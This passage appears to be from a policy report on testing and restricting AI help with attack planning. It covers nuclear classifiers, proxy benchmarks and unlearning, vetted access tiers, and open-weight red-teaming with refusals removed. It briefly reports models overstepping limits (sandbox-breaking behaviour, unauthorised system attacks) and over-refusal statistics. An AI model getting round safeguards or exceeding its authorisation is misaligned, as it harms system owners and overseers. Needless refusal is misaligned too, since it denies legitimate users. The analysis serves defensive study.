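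The argument for publishing anything is that secret findings put little pressure on anyone. Hassan, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027, plans to hold one of her first hearings on AI risks, according to Mascaro. A confidential letter to four companies might have led to the same technical changes, but voters and most lawmakers would not have known that the changes were needed. Announcing that chatbots can help with an attack also does little harm by now, because attackers have been using them for that purpose since at least 2025.

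GAO should be accountable too, because without the prompts, outsiders cannot tell how much skill the investigators needed or how much of each plan they supplied themselves. A plan that an investigator assembled from 300 careful exchanges is weaker evidence than one that a chatbot volunteered. GAO already issues restricted reports on some subjects, so it could put the full exchanges in a restricted version. It could also have independent reviewers examine them, as with the benchmark, and report how much the chatbots contributed.

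About seven months passed between the tests and their publication, which gave companies time to make changes. A better procedure would have been to retest the chatbots before publishing, so that GAO could report whether the weakness remained. The report would then have described a past danger, at least on those platforms, or GAO would have had a stronger finding and a better reason to leave out details.

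The operators of any real places named in a plan should hear about it before the public does, because they can fix the weak points. Investigators should decide what to publish before they start, when they do not yet have a striking answer they want to show people.

A volunteer group could delete the chatbots' plans once its reviewers had finished, but an audit office may need to keep them as evidence for its findings. It could store the plans offline and apart from the prompts, so that someone who stole the prompts saved for a future retest would not also get four plans that experts had already checked.

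## Testing for nuclear secrets without disclosing them

GAO could ask a bomb-squad commander whether a chatbot's plan would work. Answers about nuclear weapons are harder to grade because many of the correct ones are state secrets. An AI company's own testers cannot tell a real secret from a confidently stated error. Government specialists can, but they are not allowed to explain which parts of an answer were right. Even a verdict without an explanation reveals information. If an official marked one of ten conflicting answers as dangerous, anyone who saw the marks would know which came closest to the truth. A full answer key would be more useful to a weapons programme than most of the answers graded with it.

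On 21 August 2025, Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, announced a partial solution. It was a classifier for nuclear conversations, which Anthropic had built from information the agency was free to share.

### What the agency could pass to the company

NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The testers checked whether someone could use the model to help develop a weapon. They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed no leading AI model had been in before. This let people who knew the secrets test the model without disclosing them to outsiders. Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings, so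 outsiders don't know whether Claude produced anything secret.

After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators for distinguishing worrying conversations about developing a weapon from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it.

Indicators are also safer than secrets as the basis for a filter. If a filter blocked only true statements about weapon design, an outsider could submit many statements and learn which were true by seeing which ones it blocked. A filter that responds to what the user seems to be trying to do reveals much less.

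Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as concerning or benign. To protect users' privacy and NNSA's secrets, the two sides tested it on artificial conversations. NNSA supplied examples, and Anthropic generated more than 300 test prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

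This division of work is clever, but repeatedly refining a classifier can fit it too closely to its test prompts. Anthropic does not say whether its final figures come from prompts it had not used to refine the classifier.

### Detection and false alarms

Two rates describe how well a classifier works:

detection rate = dangerous messages flagged ÷ all dangerous messages

false-alarm rate = harmless messages flagged ÷ all harmless messages

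In the preliminary test, the nuclear classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful conversations and raised no false alarms. It labelled the other 5.2% as benign (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025).

Anthropic also reports that 96.2% of all the labels were correct. Since there were no false alarms, every mistake was a dangerous prompt that the classifier missed. These misses were 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the dangerous ones, so about 73% of the prompts were dangerous. If the test used about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of harmless prompts on average would still have about a 5% chance of labeling all 80 correctly.

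Such a rate would matter a great deal in real use, where dangerous messages are rare. Suppose that 10 in a million messages are dangerous and the classifier detects 95% of them, which is 9 or 10 messages. The table shows how many harmless messages it would also flag, and how many harmless messages a test would have to include, with no false alarms, to rule out a higher false-alarm rate with 95% confidence.

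| False-alarm rate | Harmless messages flagged | Share of flags that are right | Harmless test messages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | About 37,000 | 1 in 3,900 | About 80 |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 1 in 106 | About 3,000 |
| 0.001% | About 10 | 1 in 2 | About 300,000 |

Even with a false positive rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of the flags are wrong. Improving detection from 95% to 100% would hardly change that, since it would add, on average, half a dangerous message to the thousand harmless ones flagged.

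The harm from false alarms depends on what the company does with a flagged message. Blocking the messages would deny a thousand people an answer, but most of them would never notice a second check. Anthropic found that its classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East, which had put nuclear weapons in the news. A second step, in which an AI system summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as discussions of current events. In the invented example, a second step that cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real ones would leave about 10 harmless messages and 9 dangerous ones, few enough for a person to read them all.

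Anthropic has accepted more blocking in cybersecurity. In its *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it acknowledges that its classifiers will keep blocking some harmless or borderline requests while it works on their accuracy. That is defensible for a very capable model, but it inconveniences defenders, among others.

Anthropic says that the nuclear classifier works well on real conversations. The best evidence it has published is that the classifier flagged prompts from the company's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running and so had not tailored their prompts to it. But they had made the prompts deliberately concerning, which a careful attacker would not do. Measuring the detection rate in real use would require knowing how many dangerous conversations the classifier missed.

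At launch, the classifier also monitored only part of Claude's traffic, and Anthropic did not say how much. If it had monitored a fifth, it would have caught at most about 19% of dangerous messages.

### Was there a secret to protect?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and calls the whole exercise "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to stop.

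Nothing public contradicts her about the training data. However, a model may be able to produce a secret it has never read. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* recounts that in 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information, and the government classified his work. A capable model might put public facts together in the same way. The classifier could also be useful if Claude knew nothing secret, because it can alert the company to someone trying to build a weapon.

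Khlaaf's objection is hard to settle mainly because NNSA's findings are secret. Everything Anthropic has published is consistent with the testers having found nothing, in which case the classifier is a precaution with little downside. It is also consistent with their having found something alarming, and the public would then want to know how a single filter on part of the traffic could be enough.

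The arrangement also depends on good relations between a company and a government. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military uses of Claude. By March the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company, according to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026). Anthropic could keep running the classifier without NNSA, but it would have nobody with the right clearance to check the labels on new test prompts. Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through an industry body, and some might be on better terms with the government.

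Anthropic's safety reports have also given readers less information about nuclear risks. The February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 included a conclusion on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The September report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has sections on chemical and biological risks but none on nuclear risks. The change may be unrelated to the dispute.

### Asking about nearby knowledge

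Researchers without security clearances can use proxy testing, which tests a model on less dangerous knowledge that tends to accompany the dangerous kind. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, but the benchmark has no nuclear questions. Its questions cover knowledge that is a precursor to the dangerous knowledge, closely related to it or a component of it.

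Specialists wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The team dropped any question that an expert considered sensitive. Two more experts then checked every biology and chemistry question for sensitive information, and lawyers assessed whether publication complied with US export controls. The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop, but anyone can run it without handling secrets.

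It also lets researchers test "unlearning", which means altering a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge. Li and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity on hazardous text towards that of a novice, while holding it steady on ordinary text. The biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, fell from 65.5% to 29.3%. Each question has four options, so guessing alone scores 25%. If k is the share of answers that the model knows, and it guesses the rest, then

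score = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4

By this measure, the share the model knew fell from 54% to about 6%. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. However, the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need.

A proxy is useful only if it tracks the knowledge it stands in for. Li and colleagues tested this with 122 biology questions they had set aside as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning. This is good evidence for such a simple check, and it revealed nothing sensitive. But with 122 questions, chance could shift a score by about eight percentage points either way, and the check covered only biology.

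A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, the model may know the pieces without being able to combine them into the steps needed to make a weapon. They treat a low score as more informative, because a model that lacks the nearby knowledge probably lacks the dangerous knowledge too. That inference has weakened since 2024, because a model that can search the web may look up what it does not remember, which a memory test would miss.

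Developers have moved on to harder tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems. Anthropic uses it to help judge whether a model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. For the September models, Anthropic combined automated tests with evaluations run by people. These harder tests give a better measure of what a model can do, but developers have more reason to withhold the questions because they are closer to the dangerous knowledge.

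WMDP is still a standard test of unlearning. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) uses it on the same small model that Li and colleagues used. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) uses it to study whether unlearning persists over several turns of conversation. That paper lists 3,668 questions instead of 4,157, so it is worth checking that scores come from the same version before comparing them.

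### A classified benchmark for cyber capability

In June 2026, the US government order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a decision that rests with the director of NSA. Developers may volunteer to have their models assessed and to give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order forbids using these provisions to create a licensing requirement.

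The order does not explain why the benchmark has to be secret. One plausible reason is that a realistic test might use software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and publishing it would reveal them to attackers. Another is that secrecy stops developers from training their models on the questions, as with Tech Against Terrorism's prompts.

Keeping the threshold secret is harder to justify than keeping the questions secret. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, contrasts this secrecy with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying risk are public. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), warns that keeping the threshold classified could let the government widen or narrow its review without telling the public. A developer can ask whether its own model is covered, but outsiders cannot check whether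 the government treats similar models alike.

Two episodes from the summer show how little the public may learn. In June, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that, according to the head of NSA, an AI tool had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. A US official later said that Anthropic's Mythos had found vulnerabilities in such systems, but NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Associated Press, 2026). From these claims, the public cannot tell what access the model started with, or whether skilled people would have done as well. In August, NSA's deputy director did not say which companies had joined the voluntary programme, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

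The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal for strengthening the order, argues for relying on verifiable evidence rather than faith in institutions. The agencies could safely publish the number of tasks, the share that human specialists solve and the number of models above the threshold. They could also copy Li and colleagues' private check by giving the same models a harmless public test and reporting how closely the scores on the two tests agree. If the scores agreed closely, outsiders could use the public test to make their own rough comparisons.

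### Would the classified route suit terrorist planning?

Tests for nuclear secrets can rely on an agency that holds a body of secret facts. Most terrorist planning has no equivalent body of secrets, because the facts are already public and the danger comes from combining them. If GAO had checked its four attack plans against a list of secrets, all four might have passed.

The government could classify Phillips's design even though it drew on public information, because US law can treat information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it. This is the "born secret" principle in the title of the Princeton article. The principle is part of atomic energy law, and a similar rule for ordinary attack plans would also cover novels, journalism and security planners' own reports.

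The way NNSA and Anthropic divided the work would transfer to attack planning better than the secrecy would. Counterterrorism police and bomb technicians could write the indicators, a company could build the classifier and generate artificial conversations, and the specialists could check the labels. Nobody would have to share real users' messages or sensitive case files.

But the classifier would have to judge whole conversations. Suppose that, read one at a time, an attacker's messages look just like a security planner's, and the classifier flags 5% of both. If the flags are independent, it would flag at least one message in about 64% of each group's 20-message conversations. Its detection rate and false-alarm rate would be equal, so a flag wouldn't help the company tell the two groups apart. The order of the questions, and how far they narrow towards one place, might separate the groups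 better. Even then, false alarms would probably be more common than in the nuclear case, since far more people have innocent reasons to ask about crowds, guards and past attacks than about building a nuclear weapon.

A classified test would suit a narrower job, which is checking whether a model can find known weak points from public sources. Defenders do hold some secrets about conventional attacks, such as the vulnerability assessments in CISA's chemical security system. An agency could give a model only public sources, run it on a secure computer and count how many of the weak points on file it finds. If it found 12 out of 40, the agency would know which 12 to repair first. Analysts with only a search engine could attempt the same task, to show whether the model finds more than they do. The agency could publish the two totals without naming a site. Until the repairs were done, it would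 have to guard the list of 12 even more closely than the original file, because the list would show which weak points an outsider could find.

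## Vetted access, and models that cannot be recalled

A security planner and an impostor can type the same question. Models complied more often with requests that claimed a research purpose than with those that admitted a harmful one. To treat them differently, a developer needs evidence from outside the conversation. Tiered access provides some of that evidence by checking who holds the account, but a developer that releases an open-weight model gives up that check. Vetted access is well developed in cybersecurity, but people who protect buildings and crowds have almost nothing like it.

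### One model in two versions

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic offers it to the general public. Organisations that work on cyber defence or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. In Hadley's terms, the two versions have the same capability but differ in willingness.

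Fable's classifiers block high-risk cyber work, such as penetration testing (attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses), and most biology research (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. A defender with a borderline question may therefore get a weaker answer, which is usually better than none.

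Anthropic's own test gives a rough idea of what a defender loses without approval to use Mythos 5.2. Mythos rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, missing about 190, while Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off found 81.3%, missing about 340. An unapproved defender has to use Opus with its safeguards on, so the gap in practice is probably wider.

In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, which implies that roughly three-quarters of the earlier blocks were for cybersecurity. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already cut biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% in August, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology.

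Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as its predecessor's. The fall in blocks can't confirm this, since a classifier that missed more dangerous requests would also block fewer requests. A better check would be to run both classifiers on the same set of dangerous requests and publish the two detection rates.

### What Anthropic checks and keeps

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers of access to Mythos and the company's other recent models.

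| Tier | Work allowed | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, adversary emulation, developing attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

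Individual applicants need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number, and describe their security work. For the two higher tiers, they must also attest that they run background checks and use devices they control and phishing-resistant logins. An in-house red team, which attacks its own organisation's computer systems, must confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. The US government helps Anthropic review every application for Specialized Access.

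For approved users in every tier, Anthropic still bans mass destruction of data, extortion, physical damage and any request with a stated malicious intent. Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems, and the organisation needs separate permission to do security work for customers.

Anthropic also requires Fable users to accept 30 days of data retention by default, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. The verification programme requires retention too, so that the company can monitor for misuse, and by default people must be able to review the automated flags. Some organisations are exempt.

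These records help catch an impostor, but they are sensitive because defenders' questions show where they think they are weak. The chemical facilities' assessments in the CISA system that an intruder reached were sensitive for the same reason. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. That would avoid one large collection at Anthropic, but each organisation would have to protect its own data.

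### OpenAI's trusted access scheme

In April 2026, OpenAI also began to focus less on restricting what its models can do and more on verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access as they stood in May. The public got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Vetted defenders got the same model with fewer refusals for work such as malware analysis, though it still blocked requests to steal login details or attack other people's systems. A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure could try GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also helped with authorised penetration testing. OpenAI trained this version mainly to be more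 permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

By August OpenAI had a programme called Daybreak with "Blue" and "Red" tiers, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that it went first to a small number of approved customers because of concern that it could make cyberattacks much more powerful in the wrong hands. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents it as a major advance in finding and fixing flaws. Applicants rejected in May missed out mainly on permission, while those rejected in November also missed out on a more capable model.

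OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set. Vetting users cannot ensure this, because an honest user's AI agent may still attack a system without authorisation.

### Is there a route for counterterrorism analysts?

An electricity company's network team could apply for Defense Access, but approval would not change how Claude answers a colleague who asks how a small group might attack a substation on foot, because Anthropic's programme adjusts only the cyber safeguards. Anthropic has a separate programme for life scientists, and OpenAI's scheme is also for cyber defenders. None of the three is designed for someone planning the physical security of a site.

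Counterterrorism work may even count against an applicant. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains that the company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because these organisations are more likely to pass on or repurpose what they get. Government red teams can apply for cyber work, but a firm that supplies analysts to the police might struggle to qualify. Some government researchers have their own arrangements, through contacts that a security manager at a shopping centre lacks. PNNL works directly with Anthropic, and NCITE had models without safeguards to show to Congress.

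A plan for a conventional attack can fall outside the categories that companies and governments use to classify AI risks. Heath (2026) argues in *Closing the Gap* that terrorism is missing as a risk area of its own. None of the severe-risk frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind treats terrorism separately, although OpenAI's mentions terrorists as possible users of weapons of mass destruction. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not list terrorism either. The US government's agreements to test major developers' models before release cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*.

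In August, Heath proposed three remedies:

- regular red-teaming of AI models for terrorist misuse, with both public and private reports;
- a channel through which AI companies, governments and online platforms would share intelligence on how terrorists use AI;
- permanent staff and funding for the subject in AI safety institutes and regulators.

The second proposal could build on the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body where companies already share information. One of its working groups has gathered best practices for AI safety products, according to GIFCT (2025). Heath wants the channel to cover patterns of misuse and ways people get round safeguards. The collected information would help developers recognise attackers, but attackers would want it too, so members should receive only what they need to fix their own products.

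Heath, who runs a red-teaming start-up and consults for OpenAI and Anthropic, has a professional interest in the first proposal. It is still sensible, since Tech Against Terrorism's results suggest that developers neglected conventional attacks. But all three proposals aim to stop attackers, and none would give a planner access to a less restricted model. The specialist staff in the third proposal could manage such access by deciding which jobs justify it and what proof to ask for.

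*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a US centre where companies and intelligence agencies would exchange classified information on AI threats, starting with biological risks. The centre would also assess information hazards. Hersman expects that only a small group of US citizens would have clearance, so most site planners could never work there. They could benefit from her "tear line" procedure, in which the centre would write less classified versions of its findings to share more widely.

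Developers can also give defenders a model's results without giving them the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is highest when a user can steer the model directly, and much lower when the user receives only a specific output, such as a patch. In Claude Security, the company's code-scanning service, Mythos searches a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Customers on Claude's Enterprise plan can use it without joining the verification programme.

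A similar service could suit physical security well. A planner would submit details of her site and receive a list of fixes, such as posting a guard at a certain door, but not the attack plans that prompted them. Without the plans to explain the fixes, she may find it harder to persuade her managers to pay for them. The list would also reveal weak spots, so the service would have to confirm that she represents the site. Otherwise, an attacker could get the list by describing someone else's building.

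### What vetting costs

Vetting can help defenders and still keep some attackers out. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, ten of them attackers, a model that answered 42% of requests helped about 4,200 researchers and 4.2 attackers. Suppose instead that 30% of the researchers pass vetting and get every answer, one in 20 attackers does too, and everyone else uses the stricter model that answers 17% of requests. This scheme helps almost as many researchers, about 4,190, but only 2.1 attackers. The advantage disappears if attackers pass as often as researchers do.

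The benefits would be uneven, however. Each approved researcher would get everything, while the other 70%, who are likely to include the smallest organisations, would be worse off than under the 42% policy. Anthropic has tried to allow for this by admitting individuals to Defense Access and accepting other evidence from small testing firms, such as two certified testers and a recent client reference. But a two-person firm may still struggle to meet the security requirements for Red Team Access. In physical security, many people with a genuine need are volunteers at places of worship or staff at small venues, who have no equivalent certificate.

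An insider who passes the checks is harder to spot than an impostor, because asking dangerous questions is part of the insider's job. Stolen accounts are a similar problem. If each account had a 0.5% chance of being stolen in a year, and thefts were independent, an organisation with 75 users would have about a 31% chance of losing at least one, and an organisation with 25 would have about a 12% chance. This is a good reason to limit seats and require strong logins. Withdrawing access afterwards prevents further questions, but whoever used the account keeps the answers they already received.

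Whoever vets defenders also gains power over them. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic describes no appeal to anyone outside the company.

Governments have power over the company in turn. On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disputed the decision, arguing that the government had reacted to a narrow way round the safeguards. According to Hersman, the company restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement. Hersman describes the government's use of its controls as seemingly punitive and arbitrary. Approved defenders lost their tools for more than two weeks although they had done nothing wrong. A foreign hospital or power company that relied on Mythos would have had no say in the decision.

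### Section 58 and the analyst's own files

Even with access, an analyst may need a legal reason to keep what the model writes. Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Parliament extended the offence in 2019 to cover viewing such material online, and raised the maximum sentence to 15 years. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the person intended terrorism, and the offence can cover material that is already public.

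The House of Lords narrowed the offence in *R v G* and *R v J* (2009), holding that the information must by its nature call for an explanation. This excludes everyday information that is useful to people in general. The distinction is similar to the one between operational knowledge and a general account of a threat. The offence would probably cover a detailed, workable plan for attacking a named site, and it does not depend on whether a person or an AI system wrote the plan.

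The Act provides a defence for anyone with a reasonable excuse. Once a defendant produces enough evidence to raise it, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The Act gives journalism and academic research as non-exhaustive examples. A planner who protects a site for a living has a strong case, especially if her employer requested the work in writing and she stored the plan securely and deleted it when she had finished.

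A volunteer who asks a chatbot how someone might attack his mosque or synagogue may have an equally good reason but no written instructions to prove it. An AI company's approval could support his account, but it would not give him legal permission, because a court would decide whether his excuse was reasonable. The defence also applies only once someone is charged, so cautious people may avoid useful work rather than rely on it. A service that suggested security fixes instead of attack plans would also reduce this legal risk, because its users would have less dangerous material on file.

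### Apertus 1.5, a model anyone can download

None of these controls work once a model's weights are released. Anyone with the files can remove the model's refusals and use it without being vetted or having their questions logged. Protection therefore has to come from limits on what the model can do, and the most durable way to limit it is to keep hazardous knowledge out of its training data.

The Swiss project behind Apertus 1.5 tested for this before release. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) presents two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The project publishes the training data and code as well as the models. Users must accept an acceptable use policy before downloading the models, and the project can send them updates, but it cannot make anyone delete an old copy.

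For scenarios with malicious users, the testers examined two versions of each model, one as released and one with its refusals removed. They worked in five languages. They held several long conversations with the released versions while pretending to have an innocent interest. A report on the results, with a recommendation from the project's head of safety and security, informed the decision to release the models.

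One test covered "dual use and insurgency", meaning specific military knowledge that could also help someone prepare a terrorist attack on civilians. Neither version gave any useful information in the cases the testers analysed. In a separate test on weapons intended to kill indiscriminately, the versions without refusals produced realistic-looking recipes, but none was sufficient on its own or added anything to what was on the web. That test left out biological and nuclear weapons, which the team thought too difficult for the home-based attacker it had in mind.

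Testing a version without refusals was the right choice for an open-weight model. A standard version's refusals offer little protection once someone can remove them, as the modified models in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot showed.

The insurgency result is still hard to interpret because Xu and colleagues do not give the number of cases or explain who judged the answers. If the testers had tried 20 questions and found nothing useful, the true share of useful answers could still be as high as 14%. With 300 questions, the limit would be about 1%. Xu and colleagues could safely have published the number of cases even if the questions had to stay secret.

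The models also contain a good deal of related knowledge. The larger one scored 56.9% on WMDP, the proxy test of weapons knowledge, or about 43% after correcting for guessing. Its poor performance on weapons may therefore be due more to a limited ability to combine facts than to missing facts. Someone could later add a search tool or train the model further, and the project can't undo the release.

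Apertus also shows that refusals can burden the people who leave them in place. On a difficult set of questions designed to reveal excessive caution, the larger model refused 2.9% after an early stage of training and 67.6% in its final form. Some of those questions deserved a refusal, so the absolute figures mean little, but the rise is large. An attacker can remove the refusals, while an honest analyst using the standard version will face many of them.

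### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether a developer can build a model that never learns dangerous material. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data from which they had removed biology text that could help someone make a weapon. The filtered models knew much less about that material and showed no measurable loss in other subjects.

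The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, while safeguards added to finished models typically failed after a few dozen steps. This matters for open-weight models because anyone with the files can keep training them.

Later work found that filtering can be more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The models lost less of their other knowledge than with document filtering. The method also worked better on larger models. The largest filtered model did about as well on medicine as an unfiltered one trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing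 power. These results are encouraging, but the models were far smaller than today's leading ones.

O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the conversation or the model found it with a search tool. This is an important weakness of filtering, but it can also help defenders. An agency could give a filtered model its own restricted documents on an offline computer and get a useful analysis, while an attacker would first have to find the documents. If the same information is on the public web, however, filtering only adds the step of searching for it.

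Attack planning is also much harder to filter than biology. The most dangerous biology is mostly in specialist texts, but an attack plan may draw on maps, news reports, histories of wars and ordinary facts about how buildings work. Removing all of that would leave a model that knew little about the world. A narrower filter could remove manuals on explosives without touching history or journalism, and it would probably be worth using, but it would not stop a capable model from working out which entrance has the fewest guards.

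Successful filtering would also make the model less useful for imitating an attacker, because a planner who wants to know how an insurgent group would behave needs a model that has learned something about insurgency. The Apertus result is reassuring if it means that attackers would get nothing useful from the model, but then the model wouldn't help planners either.

### The case for open release

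Privacy is a strong reason for defenders to want open-weight models. A planner can run one on a computer with no network connection, so no AI company receives the details of her site or keeps them for 30 days. This greatly reduces the risk that an outsider steals her questions and the model's answers, although she still has to protect her own files. A small organisation that can afford a suitable computer can also start work without waiting for approval.

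Open release also allows more scrutiny. Outsiders can repeat and extend the Apertus tests, which nobody can do with GAO's test or NNSA's. The project also publishes its training data, so outsiders can search it for material on a dangerous subject, which they could not do if only the model's files were released.

Xu and colleagues stress independence most. They think language models are becoming infrastructure, and want public institutions to build an alternative so that people don't have to depend on a few companies. The June takedown strengthens their argument. A Swiss power company that runs Apertus on its own computers can keep using it whatever Anthropic or the US government decides.

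Critics of open release can reply that attackers get the same privacy and independence, and that a developer cannot recall a model once its files are public.

The risk of releasing an open-weight model depends largely on what it adds to the models people can already download. If Apertus 1.5 is no better at planning attacks than existing open-weight models, its release adds little risk. In a cyber test, an outside security firm found it much less useful for attacks than other common open-weight models. The same argument would not justify releasing the weights of a model as capable as Mythos, because attackers have nothing comparable to download. However, open-weight models have tended to catch up with closed ones in less than a year, so restricting access mostly delays when attackers can get similar capabilities.

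Anthropic had that delay in mind in April, when it first gave Mythos to a small group of organisations so they could find and fix software flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers. Such a head start is useful in cybersecurity, where defenders can fix a flaw and send the repair to millions of computers. Protecting buildings takes longer, because each one needs its own barriers, guards and budget. Site planners would therefore need access earlier than network defenders, but they currently have no comparable scheme to apply to.
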